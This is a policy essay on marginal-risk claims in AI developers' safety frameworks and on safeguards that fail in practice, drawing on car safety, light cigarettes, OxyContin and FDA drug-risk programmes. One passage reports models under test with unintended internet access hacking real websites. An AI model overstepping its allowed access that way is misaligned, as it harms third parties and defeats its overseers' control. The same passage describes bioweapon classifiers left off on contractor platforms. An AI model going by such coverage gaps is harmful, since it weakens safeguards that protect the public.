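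OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower clause, which says OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. The requirement to stay more protective prevents OpenAI from simply matching the other developer's safeguards, but it is easy to meet if that developer has almost none.

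A competitor's release affects only some parts of the framework. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new model cannot make OpenAI's model count as less capable. Anthropic similarly uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. However, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, so a competitor's release can influence that judgment even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause.

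Other companies give less detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance, partly because version 3.0 of its framework lets the company justify deployment by citing marginal risk relative to competitors. Meta's February 2025 framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, treats a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could both fall outside that category, since the scenario could occur with either one.

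The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, commits companies to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they proceed. But it exempts a model from the commitment on protection against theft and leaks if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use competitors as a baseline for safety risks, such as a model's behaviour in ordinary use.

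The Code also has a provision on "similarly safe" models, which is easy to confuse with a competitor clause. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a related exemption from publishing summaries of safety documents. Both exemptions depend on resembling a model that passed, whereas OpenAI's clause involves a comparison with a model whose safeguards are worse.

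### How small marginal risks add up

Suppose five companies offer similar systems that help criminals. The first system creates 10 units of expected harm because it gives criminals a new ability, and each further system adds 1, for a total of 14. With all five on the market, withdrawing any one would lower the total only to 13, so each company truthfully reports a marginal risk of 1. The five reports sum to 5 and leave out the other 9 units, which would disappear only if all five systems were withdrawn.

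The reports would add up correctly if each company measured its risk once, at release, against the systems already available. The figures would be 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. But the first company could report 1 the next time it reviewed the same system. If all five were preparing their releases at once and each assumed the other four would go ahead, none of them would report the 10.

A limit of 2 units per company would allow all five systems. If society would tolerate at most 8 units in total, even four companies withdrawing together could not meet that limit, because the remaining system would still do 10 units of harm. A regulator could instead divide the total of 14 units equally and assign each company 2.8, but those shares cannot be used to predict what happens if one company withdraws.

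Marginal figures also cannot show whether the systems do net good as a group. If each system adds 2 units of benefit, each company finds a net value of +1. If the benefits add up without overlapping, the five systems produce 10 units of benefit and 14 of harm, so the group does net harm. But benefits can overlap just as harms do. If the first system brought 30 units of benefit and each further one added 2, the total would be 38 and the group would do 24 units of net good, yet each company would still report +1.

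A reader's comment on the essay *marginal risk is bs* gives a more extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines what happens, and there is a 90% chance that its system is fatally misaligned. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with three developers and would be 86.4% with two, so each developer can say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points. Those three increases add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk.

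The gap depends on the kind of harm. Wrong medical advice mostly hurts the people who receive it, so five chatbots with separate users do about five times the harm of one, and the companies' reports add up to the correct total. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Some models do more harm together than separately. If two models do 1 unit of harm each when used alone but 5 in total when criminals combine them, withdrawing either would remove 4 units, so the two reports would sum to 8 units when the actual total is 5.

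Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for a company to match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing total criminal misuse. Criminals must know about the rival's model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and the two models must not be more useful together than either is alone. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal might well use a famous model with weakened safeguards even if a more dangerous but obscure one was already available.

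The baseline can also drift over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, each release can appear to add little risk even as the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. If ten successive models each add 1 unit of risk, each report shows an increase of only 1 unit, although the total has risen 10 units above the first baseline. As *marginal risk is bs* points out, a company can also make any increase look smaller by dividing it among more frequent releases.

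### Would a lone pause help?

Despite these problems, marginal risk is the right measure of harm for a company deciding what to do alone. If withdrawing its system would lower total harm from 14 units to 13, the company would prevent only 1 unit of harm. If the system also brings 2 units of benefit that nobody else would supply, withdrawing it makes the world worse off by 1 unit.

Anthropic makes a stronger version of this argument. It expects that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. The policy presents this as a likely future situation.

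The marginal risk of a careful company's release may sometimes be negative. Suppose a rival's chatbot misses 250 emergencies per million uses, nurses miss 100 and the new chatbot misses 150. If half of the new chatbot's users would otherwise have used the rival's and half would have called a nurse, the rival's chatbot and the nurses would together have missed 175, so the release prevents 25 misses. If only a fifth would have used the rival's and the rest would have called a nurse, the total would have been 130, so the release causes 20 more. The developer therefore needs evidence of what its users would otherwise have done, as well as evidence that its chatbot is safer than the rival's.

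The main weakness of the collective-action argument is that it assumes the risks from other systems are unavoidable. A company that releases a system or weakens its safeguards may prompt competitors to follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In the example where the five systems bring 10 units of benefit and do 14 of harm, a lone pause loses 1 unit of net value, but a pause by all five gains 4. A company should then pause alone if it thinks this has more than a one in five chance of persuading the other four to stop. Nobody has good evidence about that probability, and a pause might instead encourage rivals to speed up.

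Even a company that takes its rivals' behaviour as fixed may estimate its marginal risk badly. It must judge how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, often without access to either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, and it applied them anyway. Judging someone else's model is harder, and commercial pressure tempts companies to conclude that a rival's safeguards are worse than their own.

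Others object to marginal risk on moral grounds. *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of an equally careless laboratory does not excuse it. That is surely right, but the example is not a strong objection to marginal risk, because the second laboratory nearly doubles the danger, so its marginal risk is large. Williams and colleagues give a better example, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two would have caused the same fatal disease. Each mine's marginal contribution is zero, since the other four would have been enough, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. Courts may also reject a company's defence that its marginal risk was small.

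The collective-action argument also supports binding every company at once. A government that can do so is choosing between 14 units of harm and none, with the benefits of all five systems at stake, so it needs estimates of the total harms and benefits. Anthropic thinks that outside bodies overseeing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. It also promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances. For example, it would delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, or if every competitor with one could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic could not yet match their precautions. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those circumstances apply. Some employees of AI companies want governments to do the coordinating, and have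 asked them in an open letter to "pace" the development of the most advanced systems. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, discusses the letter.

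## Can a mitigation leave total harm unchanged or make it worse?

A safeguard can pass its tests and still leave total harm unchanged or increase it. It can change how people behave, how many use the product and what they turn to instead, and the net-value formula includes none of these effects. Developers can also misjudge a safeguard because their test measures something other than harm, or because the safeguard is not running everywhere they think it is.

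### Wider use

The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), an American report on less harmful tobacco products, calculates total harm by multiplying the harmfulness of each use, the amount each person uses and the number of users. A mitigation that halves the harmfulness of each use leaves total harm unchanged if total use doubles. If it cuts harmfulness by 90%, use must grow tenfold to cancel the gain.

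Wider use also increases the total benefit, so the net value of each use matters. The chatbot with a benefit of 40 and a harm of 100 per million uses had a net value of −60 without a filter and −10 with one. At 100,000 uses, the unfiltered version loses 6 units. If a health service offers the chatbot more widely because of the filter, and people use it a million times, the loss is 10 units. The benefit has grown from 4 units to 40, but the harm has grown from 10 to 50. The filtered version loses less overall only if people use it fewer than 600,000 times. If a better filter raised the net value to +5 per million uses, every additional use would do good on average.

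A modest improvement can also be valuable if many people use it. The Institute of Medicine quotes a remark that a virtually harmless cigarette smoked by 1% of the population would reduce disease less than a somewhat more harmful one smoked by 80% of smokers. If all smokers smoked equally, removing all the harm for 1% of them would lower total harm by 1%, while removing a fifth of the harm for 80% would lower it by 16%.

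Making an activity safer does not always attract more people to it. A review of sex education cited by the Institute of Medicine found no significant increase in the frequency of sex in any of the 11 studies that measured it, although opponents had feared that sex education would encourage teenagers to have sex earlier. Four studies of schools that gave out condoms also found little sign of more sexual activity.

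But several of those condom programmes did not increase condom use either. Students in Seattle took many condoms from school clinics and vending machines, perhaps instead of getting them elsewhere, and used condoms no more often than before. Students who were no better protected had little reason to take more risks, so these results are weak evidence of how people respond to a measure that works. One programme, part of a wider AIDS prevention effort, did raise condom use.

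### Drivers in safer cars

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety measure by changing their behaviour in a way that cancels part of its effect. The best-known claim about it concerns the 1966 American rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices in cars. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) found evidence that drivers took more risks after the rules came in. In a later interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls comparing actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the rules. He could find no benefit, because accidents had become less harmful but more frequent, and about as many drivers were killed.

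In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) describes the result differently, saying Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside the cars offset the effect on people inside them. Robertson notes that Peltzman based this conclusion on trends in published death figures and economic variables, while other researchers had found that belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars.

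Later tests mostly found that the rules saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in data over time, but the devices' direct effect was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no compensation. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1993 study in which air bags reduced road deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%. Total deaths fell, but more pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the cars died, which suggests that some drivers had become less careful.

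*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* points out that most tests of the hypothesis found some compensation, but they used totals for large populations, which cannot show whether the drivers with safer cars were the ones taking more risks.

Racing drivers may fully offset safety improvements by driving faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. A racing driver knows the car well and can win by going faster, while most people driving to work have much less to gain from speed.

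How people respond to a safety measure also seems to depend on whether they notice it. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, whom the Institute of Medicine quotes, found no measurable response to safety measures that are largely invisible to the user. Better brakes, which a driver can feel, are likely to lead to faster driving. Evans also found no response to measures that only make crashes less severe. But in the Formula One study, racing drivers responded more strongly when a crash became less likely to kill them.

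Users of the symptom chatbot cannot see that its maker has filtered the training data, but they would see a badge saying that doctors had checked its safety. Suppose that, per million uses, the chatbot wrongly reassures 300 people with emergencies, and a third of them phone a nurse anyway and get help. That leaves 200 missed emergencies. A filter that halves the wrong answers should reduce this to 100, but if the badge persuades people to stop phoning, all 150 emergencies that the chatbot still gets wrong will be missed. If two thirds had phoned before, the filter and badge together would raise the number of missed emergencies from 100 to 150.

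The developer could find out which of these will happen by giving two groups of users the same answers, showing the badge to only one group, and counting how many in each group phone the clinic. The developer cannot learn this from data on cars.

### Light cigarettes

In the 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that painting tobacco tar on mice could cause tumours. Health authorities concluded that lower-tar cigarettes would probably cause less cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) describes what happened when manufacturers started making them.

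The US Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a smoking machine that took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. By this measure, average tar in the cigarettes Americans bought fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Much of the reduction came from small holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers.

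Smokers also took bigger, faster or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they were used to. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, they took in more tar as well. The National Cancer Institute found that people who switched brands by choice appeared to compensate completely for the lower nicotine. Manufacturers knew that smokers would do this and designed cigarettes that made it easy. A 1975 company memo recorded tests in which smokers got the same amounts of tar and nicotine from light and regular cigarettes.

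Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. But when the American Cancer Society repeated a large study more than 20 years later, smokers' risk of lung cancer had risen, although tar levels had fallen sharply. The rise remained after researchers allowed for how much and how long people had smoked.

The National Cancer Institute suggests why the earlier studies may have misled people. Smokers who chose low-tar brands were often worried about their health and may have been more likely to cut down or quit later, which would make the cigarettes look safer than they were. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes smoked could make this error worse. If a smoker went from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones, the adjusted analysis would compare them with people who smoked 25 regular ones, which would hide the increase.

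The National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence did not show any public health benefit from 50 years of changes in cigarette design. The Institute of Medicine found far less benefit, if any, than the machine readings would predict. It added that light cigarettes might have increased total harm if they kept people smoking who would otherwise have quit, or attracted people who would not have smoked. Manufacturers aimed these brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting. There is therefore strong evidence that light cigarettes failed to help, and it is plausible but less certain that they increased total harm.

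### Safety benchmarks as proxies

AI developers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for their scale.

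In about two thirds of the benchmarks, the model gets one message and gives one answer. But a user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question until the model answers. These benchmarks don't measure the effect of rephrasing, much as the smoking machine didn't measure the effect of covering the holes.

Benchmark scores also measure harm only indirectly. Designers turn a broad idea such as toxicity into a set of prompts and reduce the model's answers to a number. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users. The score also leaves out how often people ask dangerous questions. Suppose two chatbots each give a bad answer to 2% of such questions. If one gets a dangerous question in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the other in 1 of every 100, the first will give 20 bad answers per million conversations and the second will give 200.

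Yu and colleagues argue that high scores can create a false sense of security. They reviewed benchmarks but did not measure how people respond to the scores, so their review does not show that this happens. It also does not show that models with better scores do as much harm as the others. Researchers were eventually able to compare the machine readings for light cigarettes with death rates. To make a similar check, a developer needs records of what happened to users, such as how many people needed emergency care after the symptom chatbot told them to stay at home.

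### Substitution after OxyContin changed

A safeguard can reduce the harm from one product while people move to another that is just as dangerous. OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused the original pill could crush it and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) analyses survey data in which OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% nationally over the next four years. Over the same period, heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

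The timing alone does not prove that the new pill caused the increase, because governments were also restricting opioids in other ways. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If the new pill was responsible, heroin deaths should have risen most where people had misused OxyContin most. Before 2010, the level and trend of heroin deaths were similar in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards, deaths rose faster in the states with high misuse. Each percentage-point drop in misuse led to an estimated 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied nationally, this estimate would explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

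The result held when Alpert and colleagues accounted for state prescription monitoring programmes, and when they left out Florida, which had closed many clinics that sold opioids freely. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion with monthly data. Using a statistical test, they dated the change in the trend in heroin deaths to September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Heroin deaths rose most in states that already had a large heroin market and heavy use of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin. Deaths from other opioids stopped rising, but for each death prevented, one more person died from heroin.

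However, a review that Alpert and colleagues discuss argues that the new pill was not the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. They reply that this does not explain why deaths rose so much faster from that year. *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (2020) used a national drug survey to study people who had misused OxyContin. It found less misuse of painkillers and no relatively greater increase in the number who started using heroin. These findings are hard to reconcile with a large shift to heroin, though deaths could also rise if existing heroin users began to use more.

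Together, the two studies of deaths are good evidence that the new pill saved few lives, if any, in its first years. They do not show that such pills never help. Substitution was greatest where heroin was easy to get, and a pill that is hard to crush might prevent some people from becoming addicted, which would take longer to reduce deaths.

The symptom chatbot could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 200 people with emergencies ask the hardest questions, and the chatbot misses 60 of those emergencies. A stricter filter refuses all 200 questions, preventing those 60 misses. If those people ask an online forum instead, and the forum misses 70 of the emergencies, total misses rise from 60 to 70. The developer's records would show only the 60 misses prevented.

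### Safeguards that are not running

A safeguard can also fail to reduce harm because it is absent where people need it most. Wearing a seat belt in the front seat roughly halves the risk of moderate to fatal injury. But research cited by the Institute of Medicine found that laws requiring people to wear seat belts had a relatively modest effect on deaths, partly because many people ignored the laws. Unsafe drivers may have been the least likely to start wearing a belt.

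In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for blocking answers that could help someone make a biological weapon had not covered the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody saw the problem in the usual logs.

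Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies could not have screened out a would-be attacker. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of these companies before April 2026, for example in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

To look for misuse, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found a few conversations on topics that could have both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

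The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about an attacker who took a red-teaming job, whose questions would have looked like part of the work. If the 30 conversations came from the 378, the sample had only about an 8% chance of including any particular conversation. The review also depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous questions.

The gap also affected an earlier safety claim. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider the contractor platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". A blog post about the new document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the change concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that it had "other, similar issues" it did not know about.

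In another failure, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover in April 2026 that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological classifiers that block answers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes a separate case in which models being tested had unintended internet access and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

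Even a small gap in a mitigation's coverage can matter if attackers look for it. Suppose a classifier removes 95% of the harm wherever it runs, and covers 98% of the traffic. If harm were spread evenly across the traffic, the classifier would remove about 93% of the total. If attackers found the uncovered part and did a fifth of all the harm there, it would remove only 76%. To detect the gap, the developer would have to send test questions that the classifier should block through every route into the model, and check that it blocks and records them each time. Testing the classifier itself more thoroughly would not reveal the gap.

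## How does medicine decide whether a safeguard makes a treatment worth using?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a new drug safe and effective before a company can sell it. Every drug can harm somebody, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks (*Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*, 2023). A drug company therefore has to show benefits, which the developer of a safety case can usually leave out. If the company proposes a safeguard such as regular blood tests, the FDA has to decide whether the drug does more good than harm with the safeguard in place.

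### The FDA's framework

The FDA's reviewers fill in a table with four rows: the condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. In each row they record the evidence, its uncertainties, and their conclusions and reasons. They then make an overall judgement. The method is qualitative, so they don't have to convert hallucinations and infections into one unit, as the net-value formula would require.

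Clozapine, an antipsychotic that the FDA approved in 1989, shows what goes into each row. The figures come from the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a staff briefing for outside advisers.

Roughly a fifth to a third of people with schizophrenia still have psychotic symptoms after adequate treatment with other drugs, and about 5% of people with the disease die by suicide. Because the condition is severe, the FDA accepts more risk in a drug for these patients than in one for a mild complaint or in a preventive medicine for healthy people.

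The FDA uses the row for current treatments as the baseline. A new drug does not have to beat existing ones to be approved, but the FDA tolerates less risk when safer treatments are available. Clozapine is the only drug approved for treatment-resistant schizophrenia, and when two other antipsychotics have not worked, trying a third instead of clozapine seldom helps.

Clozapine's benefits are large. In a trial of patients for whom at least three other drugs had failed, 30% of those who took clozapine improved within six weeks, compared with 4% of those who took another antipsychotic. A later two-year trial followed 956 people at high risk of suicide. The chance of a serious suicide attempt, or of going into hospital to prevent one, was 24% on clozapine and 32% on the comparison drug.

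The risk that shaped its regulation is severe neutropenia, a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. In early American trials, an estimated 1.3% of patients developed it within a year. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 4 or 5 deaths per 1,000 patients in the first year.

A blood test can detect the falling cell count in time to stop the drug. By August 1997, when American patients were having weekly tests, only 3% of 585 cases had been fatal. This suggests that testing prevented about 90% of the deaths, but the comparison is rough. Weekly tests find cases that would otherwise go unnoticed, which lowers the fatality rate without saving anyone, and doctors had also become better at treating the infections. But tests also let doctors stop the drug before the count falls to the severe level, and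 the fatality rate doesn't count the severe cases this prevents.

The FDA treats monitoring as a source of uncertainty about a drug if trials haven't studied it or clinics would struggle to carry it out. It also looks for other ways to make the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, such as limiting it to a narrower group of patients or lowering the dose. If patients can tell early whether the drug is helping, those it doesn't help can stop before they run much of the risk. For vaccines and opioids, the FDA also considers people who don't take the drug, such as those who might catch the disease or misuse someone else's pills.

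The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks across the whole intended population, so it may refuse a drug that some patients would gladly take. This can happen when the average benefit is modest and doctors cannot predict who will suffer irreversible harm.

### Approval that depends on a safeguard

According to the FDA, the printed information for doctors and patients is enough to keep the benefits of most drugs above their risks. For a few drugs, the agency requires the manufacturer to design and run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section allows the agency to require one when it is "necessary to ensure that the benefits of the drug outweigh the risks". Officials must consider how many people will use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much they are expected to benefit, how long they will take it and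 how bad the side effects are.

A light REMS may consist of a leaflet for patients. A strict one can require doctors and pharmacies to register and complete training, and can forbid pharmacists to dispense the drug without proof of a laboratory test. The law requires the FDA to avoid unduly burdening patients' access to the drug.

In the notation of the net-value formula, a drug needs a REMS when its harm *H* exceeds its benefit *B* without one, and it should be sold only if *B* − *b* − *c* exceeds (1 − *e*)*H* with one. The drug's net benefit therefore depends on how much harm the safeguard removes, and if it removes less than the FDA assumed, the approval itself may be wrong. The relevant *e* is the share of harm removed in ordinary clinics, which can be far below the share that would be removed if everybody followed the instructions.

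### Liver tests that few patients had

Troglitazone, a pill for type 2 diabetes, reached American patients in 1997. In studies, 1.9% of the people taking it had markedly raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, compared with 0.6% on a placebo. After it went on sale, doctors began to report liver failure. LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health, puts the rate of significant liver injury at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 patients.

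The FDA responded by recommending regular liver tests. By October 1997, the drug's packaging carried a warning and a recommendation to test, according to *Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now*. In December the agency called for more frequent tests and wrote to doctors, and it wrote to them again the following July. An officer of the American Diabetes Association, quoted in *Rezulin can cause liver failure in diabetics*, thought the benefits outweighed the risk "if the recommended testing is followed".

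Most patients did not get all the recommended testing. In *JAMA* in 2001, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues reported on the insurance records of about 7,600 patients. The share who had a liver test before starting the drug rose from 15% before the warnings to about 45% after four rounds of them, but fewer than 5% had received all the recommended tests by their third month. If a full course of tests prevented 80% of liver failures and a partial course prevented none, fully testing 5% of patients would prevent 4% of the failures.

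Better compliance might not have been enough either, because in some patients the liver went from normal to irreversibly damaged in less than a month, too fast for a monthly test. *FDA panel says Rezulin should not be used as monotherapy* reports that British regulators had already refused in March 1999 to let the drug back onto their market, although the company had offered more liver monitoring.

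The American manufacturer withdrew troglitazone in March 2000, at the FDA's request. By then the agency had received reports of at least two dozen cases of liver failure that ended in death or the need for a transplant. Two newer drugs, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, were also available, and they worked in the same way but were less harmful to the liver. Troglitazone still lowered blood sugar, but it offered almost no benefit over the newer drugs that could justify the risk that remained however well doctors tested for liver damage.

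### Drugs that came back for fewer patients

The FDA approved alosetron for irritable bowel syndrome in February 2000. By November it had received reports of 49 cases of ischemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, and 21 of serious complications of constipation. Some patients died. Irritable bowel syndrome can make life miserable but does not kill people, so a fatal side effect was hard to justify. The FDA offered the manufacturer a restricted distribution programme as an alternative to withdrawal, but the company withdrew the drug.

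Thousands of patients protested the withdrawal, many saying nothing else had helped them. In June 2002 the FDA (2002) allowed Lotronex back for a smaller group: women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant disease whom conventional treatment had failed. Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme. According to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002), this was the first time the agency had let a drug return after a safety withdrawal, and an official said strong patient demand was behind the decision.

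Restricting a drug to fewer patients can make it worth using by excluding those who gain least, even if it remains just as dangerous to each person who takes it. Suppose the drug causes 20 units of harm, spread evenly across 1,000 patients. If all were mildly ill, they would gain 10 units of benefit, and if all were severely ill, they would gain 60. With 800 mildly ill and 200 severely ill patients, the benefits are 8 and 12 units, so the total is 20 and the net value is zero. If only the 200 severely ill patients take the drug, they gain 12 units and suffer 4, for a net value of +8, because the restriction removes 80% of the harm but only 40% of the benefit.

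The FDA ended alosetron's REMS in 2023. *FDA Eliminates REMS for Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride)* (2023) gives the agency's reasons. Surveyed prescribers understood the drug's risks and knew which patients it was for. Fewer people were also taking it, and other treatments had become available, so the agency did not expect use to rise again.

Natalizumab, an infusion for multiple sclerosis, a much graver disease, was also withdrawn and later reintroduced with restrictions. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and in a two-year trial it cut relapses by about two thirds. In February 2005 its makers suspended sales because patients in trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. There were three cases among roughly 3,100 trial patients, a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The drug returned in June 2006, generally for patients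 whose other treatments had failed. Doctors were to give it on its own, since two of the three patients with PML had taken it with another drug that acts on the immune system. Patients, prescribers and infusion centres had to enrol in a monitoring programme.

At that point nobody could predict which patients would develop the infection. In 2012 the FDA added to natalizumab's label a blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes the infection. Patients without antibodies had a risk below 0.1 per 1,000. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 for patients with antibodies who had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. Whether a doctor and patient judged the drug worth using could then depend on the test result.

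### Clozapine without its registry

From 1989, American pharmacies could supply clozapine only to patients having blood tests. The schedule eventually became weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six and monthly after that. In 2015 the FDA merged six manufacturers' programmes into a single REMS, in which doctors had to record each result before the pharmacy could dispense the drug.

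The merged system never fully worked. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if pharmacies required a current test result in the system. Many of these patients may well have had the test, but nobody had entered the result. Stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back, so the FDA chose not to enforce the rule. In a correction to its briefing, the FDA (2024) reports that exemptions gave 64,208 patients access to clozapine over the two most recent reporting periods.

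Clozapine also reached few of the people it could help. Just under 148,000 Americans got it from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million probably had the kind of schizophrenia it treats. The REMS was only one obstacle, since clozapine can also cause seizures, heart inflammation, dangerous constipation and severe weight gain, and many doctors are uncomfortable prescribing it.

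The FDA then investigated what the programme was achieving. In one set of insurance data, 10% or fewer of new courses of treatment followed the testing schedule perfectly, and only 41% met a looser definition. Yet the studies found very few deaths from neutropenia. One study followed 6,488 patients in the health system for military veterans for up to 23 years and found two deaths during a first course of treatment that were probably due to neutropenia.

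In November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against requiring doctors to document clozapine patients' blood test results and pharmacies to check them (*FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine REMS*, Psychiatric News, 2024). The FDA stopped expecting participation in the safety programme, known as the REMS, on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June, though it still recommends the same blood tests (*Information on Clozapine*, FDA, 2025). The agency explained that the risk of neutropenia remained but that labelling was now enough to keep the drug's benefits greater than that risk. Doctors knew far more about the danger than in 1989, and patients and carers had testified that the programme sometimes got in the way of treatment.

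So the FDA kept the safeguard and dropped the registry that enforced it. Its overall verdict on the drug did not change. The agency weighed whether the extra harm the registry prevented, part of *eH*, exceeded the benefit patients lost because of it, *b*. That loss included months of psychosis in people who could not get their pills.

The evidence for that decision is incomplete because the studies cover years when the REMS was partly running, so they cannot show what happens without it. The FDA admitted that it was unclear how much the programme had contributed to testing. Veterans may also have had more reliable testing than other patients. Only new data can show whether doctors keep testing now that pharmacists will not ask for the results.

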